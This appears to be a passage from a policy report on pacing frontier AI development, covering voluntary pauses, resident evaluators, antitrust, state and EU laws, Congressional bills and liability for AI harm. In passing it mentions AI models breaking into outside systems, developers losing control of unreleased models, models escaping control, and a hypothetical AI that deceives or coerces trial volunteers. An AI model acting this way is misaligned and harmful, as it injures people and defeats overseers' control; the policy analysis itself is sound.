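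Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market next opened. The rise could mean that investors approved of the company's caution or that they thought it would cost little, and one morning's share price is not enough to tell which.

### Does good practice spread?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company should act first even if its own restraint changes little. He calls this argument the "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, skilled people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure, and other developers can copy safety techniques that Anthropic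 publishes.

This remedy shifts incentives without government. In the example of the hundred developers, each gained $9 million by taking a safety shortcut. A developer would refuse the shortcut out of self-interest if refusing attracted engineers worth more than that to the company. This works only if recruits can see the practice. The reward may also shrink as the practice spreads, since candidates have no reason to prefer one company for something that all of them do. But a company that then abandoned the practice might lose candidates, which would help keep the practice in place.

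The adoption of outside evaluators is the best recent example of AI companies following one company's lead. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI promised to do the same within days, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord that included some form of outside evaluation. But the companies were also reacting to AI models that had broken into outside systems and to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a public warning, so they might have accepted evaluators without Anthropic's example. The accord also requires much less than Anthropic promised, because it doesn't require outside auditors to work inside the company.

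The record on more demanding commitments is worse. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and the practice spread widely. By 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organizations with a framework. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in its own framework under competitive pressure. OpenAI's pauses are not good evidence for the race to the top either, because the longer-lasting changes that followed the September pause were a response to a failure at OpenAI.

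Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. Leading gives a company more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low, which would make this a bad trade. He adds that Anthropic could exert much of the same influence from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. Amodei replies that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. That shows some willingness to make sacrifices for safety, but the strategy is justified only if the safety gains across the industry outweigh the acceleration, and nobody has measured either.

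### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders had trouble telling whether Anthropic's delay was a sacrifice. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that moving researchers to safety work was itself a sacrifice.

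An evaluator inside the company could answer the question by looking at its training plans. Under Amodei's proposal, organizations such as METR would place teams in each frontier company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. The teams would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, as well as testing the finished models. This work would not require monitoring the people who use AI. Amodei compares the teams to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

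METR's work at Anthropic gave an early indication of what access to a company's internal data can reveal. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used such data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research and concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration.

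Outsiders with access to internal data corrected Anthropic's account of the trend that a slowdown is meant to control. Anthropic may not have intended to mislead anyone, since by Amodei's account the acceleration had begun only that summer. But the correction came more than two months after the report, and the public still cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

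That reason is plausible, because details of how a company sped up its research would help a rival. It also means the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to rely on Anthropic's continued cooperation. Bank supervisors have the legal power to demand documents and punish a bank that withholds them. Evaluators invited by a company can report a violation if their agreement allows it, but they cannot order the company to stop.

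### China, competition law and incumbents

Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei replies that a modest slowdown gives up little. He compares a limit on recursive self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, which would slow China's progress and protect the American lead.

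His own figures make this difficult. In September he said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in November he said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless China also slows down, whether by agreement or for lack of chips, the lead would run out before the safety work was finished. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so international coordination is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to convince China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. Such a pause would mean giving up far more than six weeks of pretraining, and China might use the time to catch up.

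Even among American companies, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and this may include an agreement to delay better products. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

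Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to ABC News, Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company may delay its own model and explain why, as Anthropic did. It runs a legal risk when it promises a rival to delay on condition that the rival does the same. Companies need that conditional promise if each would slow down only with the others, so the law is most likely to obstruct the agreements that would help most. Congress could exempt these agreements, or a regulator could impose the limit itself so that companies would not need to agree.

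Such agreements draw antitrust scrutiny partly because they can protect companies that are already ahead. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage. Anthropic has a lot to protect, since it raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

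Whether incumbents gain depends on the rule. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up, so a leader that proposed one would be giving up part of its lead. A smaller company could still complain that the limit prevented it from overtaking. Audits and resident evaluators are more likely to favour incumbents, because a large company can spread their cost over more revenue. Exempting companies well behind the frontier would remove much of that advantage.

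### Who should set the pace

Critics who want a much longer pause have another reason to distrust a voluntary one, since the companies decide how long it lasts. In November more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, Nolan reports, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Lifland expects governments to make contested and imperfect decisions about which models to block, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

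Many people inside the companies agree that governments should be involved. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government joined in. On this view, voluntary measures are useful mainly as practice. For example, a 14-day waiting period could show which exceptions researchers ask for and how easily they can get around the rule, before anyone writes a longer waiting period into law.

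The Trump administration has preferred to let AI companies set their own pace. Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that the companies should police themselves, and his government does not want to lose its lead over China. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House has still taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments manage an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

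By December, Anthropic had begun the first of Amodei's three steps, but the second and third still needed a government willing to take them. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

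## Legal safety requirements shared by all frontier developers

Competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down, and no company can force a rival to join such an agreement. A government can impose the same duty on all of them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a law even if most companies behave well, because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public.

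### How a shared requirement changes the race

Suppose five developers are each about to release a new model. A thorough safety test costs $10 million and takes a month. It is worth $20 million to the developer that runs it, because it prevents expensive failures later, but each rival that releases a month earlier takes $15 million of the developer's profit. Compared with a market in which nobody tests, one developer's result is:

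| Who runs the test | Its gain or loss (millions) |
|---|---|
| This developer alone | −$50 |
| This developer and three of its rivals | −$5 |
| All five | +$10 |
| The four rivals but not this developer | +$60 |

No developer will test alone, but all five would gain from a law that made everyone test. The test would still cost $10 million, but a developer would no longer lose customers by running it.

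The second row shows that if the law exempts even one rival, perhaps because it is foreign or small, the other four lose money by complying and have a reason to lobby against the rule. In the last row, a developer that secretly skips the test while the others comply is $50 million better off than if it had complied too. If regulators catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter this.

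Vague rules have much the same effect as weak detection. If the law requires only "appropriate" testing, a developer can run a two-day test, call it appropriate and release almost as early as if it had run none. A regulator would then have to prove in court that two days were too few.

Even a clear and well-enforced requirement removes only the advantage of skipping the precaution it covers. Developers would still compete to build more capable models sooner, just as halibut boats kept racing under a catch limit that applied to all of them.

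### Laws in the United States and Europe

Lawmakers have mostly begun with paperwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will assess and limit severe risks. The main duties under three of the laws are:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
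|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" (above 10²⁵ operations) |
| Main safety duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework | For systemic-risk models, test them, reduce the risks and protect them from theft |
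| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York has opened registration for the companies its law will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

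Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also applies to large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

In Europe, a Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds detail that the AI Act leaves out. It gives developers two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

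The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million every minute and a half. The EU could fine it up to 3 per cent of that revenue, or $10.5 billion. In the example of the five developers, a $1 million fine would not deter cheating even if regulators caught every violation, because cheating is worth $50 million. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but negotiations with the governor reduced them.

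A company might still obey for fear of bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws. State fines can also add up if a company commits several violations. But these pressures work only if somebody notices the breach, and they probably matter least to a company that already has a poor reputation for safety.

### Publishing a plan and passing a test

Car makers could face three kinds of safety rules. A disclosure duty would make them publish their crash-test results, a process standard would make them run the tests in a particular way, and a performance requirement would bar them from selling a car that failed. Only the performance requirement would keep a dangerous car off the road if its maker were willing to sell it.

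SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write, but they can weaken those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. So the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its most demanding commitment in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The original version of the RAISE Act came closer to a performance requirement because it would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out this ban.

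In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

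Little evidence exists so far on how well companies comply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk, but had not applied the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model that its framework appeared to require at that level. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and a developer that writes its own rules can benefit from such ambiguity.

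Disclosures may also be incomplete. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, but they did not identify any particular law that had been broken. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely underestimated how fast its models were improving, as METR found Anthropic had done, might therefore not have broken any rule.

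Performance requirements avoid these problems, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and measure it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule under which each company must keep the existential risk it creates below, say, 1 per cent a month, as judged by several outside assessors with access to the company. The project admits that this is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

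Limiting each company's risk also does not limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of disaster every month, and the risks were independent, the chance of disaster within eighteen months would be about 42 per cent. With ten companies, it would be about 84 per cent. To cap the total, a regulator would have to tighten each company's limit whenever another company began frontier development.

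These assessments rest on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project notes that simpler rules, such as an equal restriction on every company's use of computing power, are harder to abuse, though they also restrain companies whose work is safe.

### How technical standards become binding

Laws rarely specify how to test a machine. Standards bodies, made up largely of engineers and company representatives, write those details. A standard is binding only if a law or contract requires it, but it has much of the same force if following it is the easiest way for a company to prove that it has obeyed the law.

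The EU relies on that second route. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard has met the legal requirements it covers. Companies may use other methods but must show that those methods are good enough.

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in 2025, but the first draft did not reach public consultation until October of that year. The Commission then proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay most of those duties until December 2027. Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Code of Practice serves as a substitute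 for standards until they exist.

The delay illustrates a general weakness of standards for AI. Engineers can standardize a crash test because they agree on how to crash a car and what to measure, but there is no comparable agreement on how to show that a model will not deceive its developers. A standard written too early could require companies to repeat an obsolete test for years. Developers know the most about current models, but they would also have an interest in keeping the test easy. California avoids the problem by requiring large developers only to explain how they take national and international standards into account.

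### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could cover every American frontier developer but could also replace stronger state laws. In June 2026 members of both parties released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

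The draft's rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act in July. By December the sponsors of three serious bills had all given up overriding stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department:

| | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release | Limits on the pace of development |
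|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | By blocking a dangerous model | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model it finds unacceptably dangerous | The regulator could cap the growth of capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would work mostly by exposing companies to scrutiny, with the power to block a model as a backup. The MONITOR Act is closer to coercive control, because a developer would need permission before each release. The SAFE AI Act combines incentives and coercion. It would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause and, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan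 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), fine those that break its rules. It would also let the government halt a model in an emergency.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until September 2028.

The legal test determines how easily a government can block a model. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's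 control. A model with a 2 per cent chance of killing a million people would cause 20,000 deaths on average, but a judge might not call that danger imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

Amodei's public proposals in November went further. He would let the government block the training, internal use, or release of a frontier model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This power is part of the second of his five principles for legislation, which also calls for mandatory testing by the government or organizations it licenses. The other principles would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, admit resident evaluators, observe a speed limit on self-improving AI, and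 accept controls on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws, but Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as now wanting a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

### A legal speed limit

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. A company that waits voluntarily falls behind any rival that doesn't, but a law would delay every American developer equally.

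The AI Futures Project tentatively suggests a wait of about nine months. It argues that the rule would slow progress most if AI became very good at improving itself, which is when a slowdown would be most valuable. People who doubt that AI will become this capable should therefore expect the rule to slow progress only a little. The public would also usually get access to a model before it began speeding up its developer's research.

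Chinese companies would be exempt from any American rule, like the exempt rival in the five-developer example. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could imitate and steal would be less advanced. That would reduce the disadvantage to the United States of acting alone, but China would still have its own researchers and chips.

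To enforce a waiting period, auditors would have to examine what a new model was doing inside the company and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would not need to watch the public, but some cases would be hard to decide. A company might say that a model was only testing safeguards when its results also helped make the next model more capable.

To address this problem, the project proposes that the government require each company to devote a share of its computing power, eventually perhaps a quarter, to safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models' capabilities would fund the work alone and give its competitors the benefits. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, rather than argue about its purpose. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's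 best systems for fear of revealing how those systems work.

### Who tests the models

A power to block dangerous models is of little use unless testers can identify them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with new releases. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

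Supporters of private testing think government rules would soon be outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers could adapt more quickly if the government held them accountable for results. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify such verifiers by 2028 (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

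Private testers need money, and the developers have most of it. Stan reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing credits that METR used to investigate a hacking incident. Anthropic's draft bill would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would rule out bribes for a particular answer, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers, much as halibut quota holders repay the cost of running their fishery.

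The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, have promised legislation, but a professor of public affairs interviewed by Stanton expected the administration to veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, and only one Republican has so far backed the SAFE AI Act.

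### Developers below the threshold

All these rules exempt most AI companies, largely because compliance has fixed costs. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but 20 per cent for one earning $10 million. Applying the same duties to everyone would therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Regulators can also inspect five developers much more thoroughly than five thousand. If the worst dangers come from the most capable models, exempting the rest reduces safety only slightly.

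However, the thresholds measure danger imperfectly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet the model performed about as well as some leading American ones. Better training methods will let more companies stay below a fixed threshold. Revenue can also be a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build superhuman AI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. In California, such a developer could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework.

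Companies below the threshold can also cause harm collectively. Suppose five large developers each add 1 percentage point to some yearly risk, and a thousand small ones each add 0.002 points. The total is 7 points, 2 of them from the small companies. A law that halves the risk from the large developers removes 2.5 points. But if it also drives customers to less careful small companies, and the number of those companies doubles, they add 2 points back. The ozone treaty's trade rules prevented this kind of leakage.

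The EU and California both have ways to keep their thresholds up to date. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold, and it can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, though the legislature has to enact them.

Extending lighter duties to smaller companies would help with harms that add up across many companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Incident reporting is a good candidate for a broad duty because it requires little of a company until something goes wrong, and reports from many small companies could reveal a pattern that none of them would notice.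 California already requires reports from frontier developers that fall below its revenue threshold, but not from the far more numerous companies that build products on other developers' models.

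## Liability for AI harm and the role of insurance

Liability has no revenue threshold, so a person injured by a company's product can sue the company whatever its size, even if no regulator foresaw the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks but developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Liability addresses this imbalance because damages move some of the cost of an accident back to the developer.

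### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

A negligence rule makes a company pay for harm it causes only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. American courts mostly apply negligence and keep strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. An American plaintiff who blames a product's design usually has to show that a safer design was practical, which is close to proving negligence, even though product liability is often described as strict.

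The example of the hundred developers can be changed so that the public bears the whole $1 trillion cost of a disaster. A shortcut still earns a developer $10 million and causes $100 million of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would decline the shortcut under strict liability, and also under negligence if it expected a court to call the shortcut careless.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general form of this result. If a company spends *x* on care, and an accident has probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *h*, society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A strictly liable company pays both parts of that sum, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society.

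Under strict liability, a court has to establish only how much harm occurred and who caused it, while under negligence it also has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the company took. Some kinds of care leave no evidence, such as how often a driver checks the mirror or how hard an engineer looks for faults before a launch. Strict liability encourages even this care without anyone monitoring the company from day to day, because the company expects to pay for any harm it causes.

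Strict liability also discourages activities that remain too dangerous even when done carefully. Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 million but cause $30 million of expected harm despite every reasonable precaution. The developer would release the model under a negligence rule, because a careful company owes nothing, but not under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $30 million in damages.

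An advantage of negligence law is that courts can raise the standard of care as knowledge improves. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Likewise, an AI developer could not defend skipping a safety test merely by showing that its rivals skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force because a court can treat them as evidence of what is reasonable. The safety frameworks that state laws require developers to publish could also serve as such evidence.

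### Companies that cannot pay

Damages, like fines, deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose each of the hundred developers is worth $10 billion. One that caused the disaster would lose everything, but a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of only $1 million. The developer therefore still gains $9 million on average by taking the shortcut, the same as when there was no liability and it bore a hundredth of the loss.

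| Developer's assets | Expected liability for one shortcut | Does a $10 million gain tempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| $200 billion | $20 million | No |
| $1 trillion or more | $100 million | No |

A company worth $200 billion declines the shortcut even though it could pay for only a fifth of the disaster. Liability therefore restrains the richest developers most, unless they move dangerous work into subsidiaries with few assets. Courts can make a parent company pay its subsidiary's damages, but usually only if the parent abused the legal separation between them.

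Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, its exact size no longer affects the company's decisions. In an essay for Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would go bankrupt, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead.

A negligence rule can sometimes deter a poor company that strict liability would not. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.10 per cent chance of causing the disaster, and taking the shortcut raises this to 0.11 per cent. Under strict liability, a developer worth $10 billion saves $1 million in expected liability by declining the shortcut. Under negligence, a developer that declines it has no liability at all, so it saves $11 million, which is more than the shortcut earns. But if courts hold a careless developer liable only for disasters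 that proper care would have prevented, the saving is again only $1 million.

A tax avoids the problem because the developer pays it before any disaster. A $10 billion company could easily pay a $100 million tax on a shortcut, but it could never pay $1 trillion in damages. Alternatively, the law could admit only companies with enough assets, which in the example would mean more than $100 billion and would exclude nearly every start-up. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can keep out parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

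Companies could also insure themselves, but they have little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. If a developer worth $10 billion bought $1 trillion of cover, 99 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. If the law required this cover, an insurer that could detect the shortcut would charge $100 million more for it, and the developer would not take the shortcut. Otherwise, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer would take the shortcut without risking even its own $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would then have made it less careful.

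Insurance therefore shifts monitoring to the insurer but doesn't remove the need for it. The insurer would have to inspect a company's safety tests and security, which is facility monitoring, but would have no reason to watch the public.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares the two approaches on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. The first and last favour liability, because developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and court costs arise only after somebody is hurt. The other two favour regulation, because no developer could pay for a catastrophe, and many victims of smaller harms, such as fraud, will never learn which model the criminal used. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that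 using both is generally best. Liability can encourage precautions beyond those a regulator knows to require.

### Harm with many possible causes

A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a hundred developers each had a 1 per cent chance of having caused a disaster, none of them would pay.

The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a malignant tumour years after her mother, while pregnant with her, took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. By four votes to three, the court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove the pills were not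 its own. *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory*, a law review note, called the decision unprecedented because it freed plaintiffs from having to identify who had harmed them.

Courts have kept the exception narrow. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a defendant with 10 per cent of DES sales did not have a substantial share. Many other courts have refused to apply the theory to products that vary more than DES, which every company made to the same formula.

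AI models vary a great deal, and market share is a poor measure of how dangerous each one is. Suppose the hundred developers have equal sales, a disaster occurs, and nobody can tell whose model caused it. If a court divides the $1 trillion by market share, each developer pays $10 billion however careful it was. A developer that declines the shortcut lowers the chance of that payment by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth only $1 million to it, so all hundred take the shortcut.

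A court could instead divide the damages according to how much each developer added to the risk. Shavell shows that this preserves the incentive to take care if the court can estimate those contributions and the companies can pay. In the example, only developers that took the shortcut would owe anything. If all hundred took it, each would face a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million, and many would therefore decline. But as they dropped out, the disaster would become less likely, while those that remained could still lose no more than $10 billion each. With ten left, each would expect to pay $10 million, the same amount it gained from the shortcut. About ten developers would keep taking the shortcut, so the added risk would fall by nine-tenths.

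Climate lawsuits have tested whether courts will divide responsibility among very many contributors. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. RWE had produced just under half a per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, or about €17,000. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe a share of such costs, even to someone on another continent. The court rejected his claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent.

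American courts have been less receptive. The Alaskan village of Kivalina, which is losing its land to the sea, sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009, partly because the village could not trace its losses to those companies. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012, ruling that Congress had already assigned a government agency to regulate emissions. Vermont and New York have since passed laws that charge large fossil fuel producers for climate damage according to their past emissions, and opponents have challenged both laws in court.

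These courts and legislatures could at least count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a court dividing responsibility for an AI disaster would have to rely on evidence about each company's conduct, such as which tests it skipped.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He would apply strict liability to harm from advanced AI, arguing that training and deploying unpredictable systems is abnormally dangerous. When a system caused a smaller harm that revealed a danger too large to insure, courts would add punitive damages for that larger danger.

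*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system it could not control, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have caused far more harm.

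Weil would calculate the punitive damages for each plaintiff as

*N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

where *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the system. The last fraction compares how far preventing this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk with the average for all the compensable injuries. It raises the award for injuries closely linked to the larger danger.

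Suppose a shortcut creates the usual $100 million of expected catastrophic harm and also a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident costing $50 million. The expected compensable harm is $5 million. If the accident happens, the victims' losses are ten times that figure, so the punitive damages are ten times $100 million, or $1 billion, which a $10 billion developer can pay. Under the formula, the developer faces a 10 per cent chance of a bill it can pay instead of a tiny chance of one it can't, and its expected punitive damages equal the full $100 million.

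Weil suggests that, in practice, courts could estimate total compensable harm from the harm the system had actually done. That would weaken the remedy considerably. In the example, the estimated total would be $50 million instead of $5 million, and the punitive damages would fall to $100 million. Because the accident happens only one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for the catastrophic risk.

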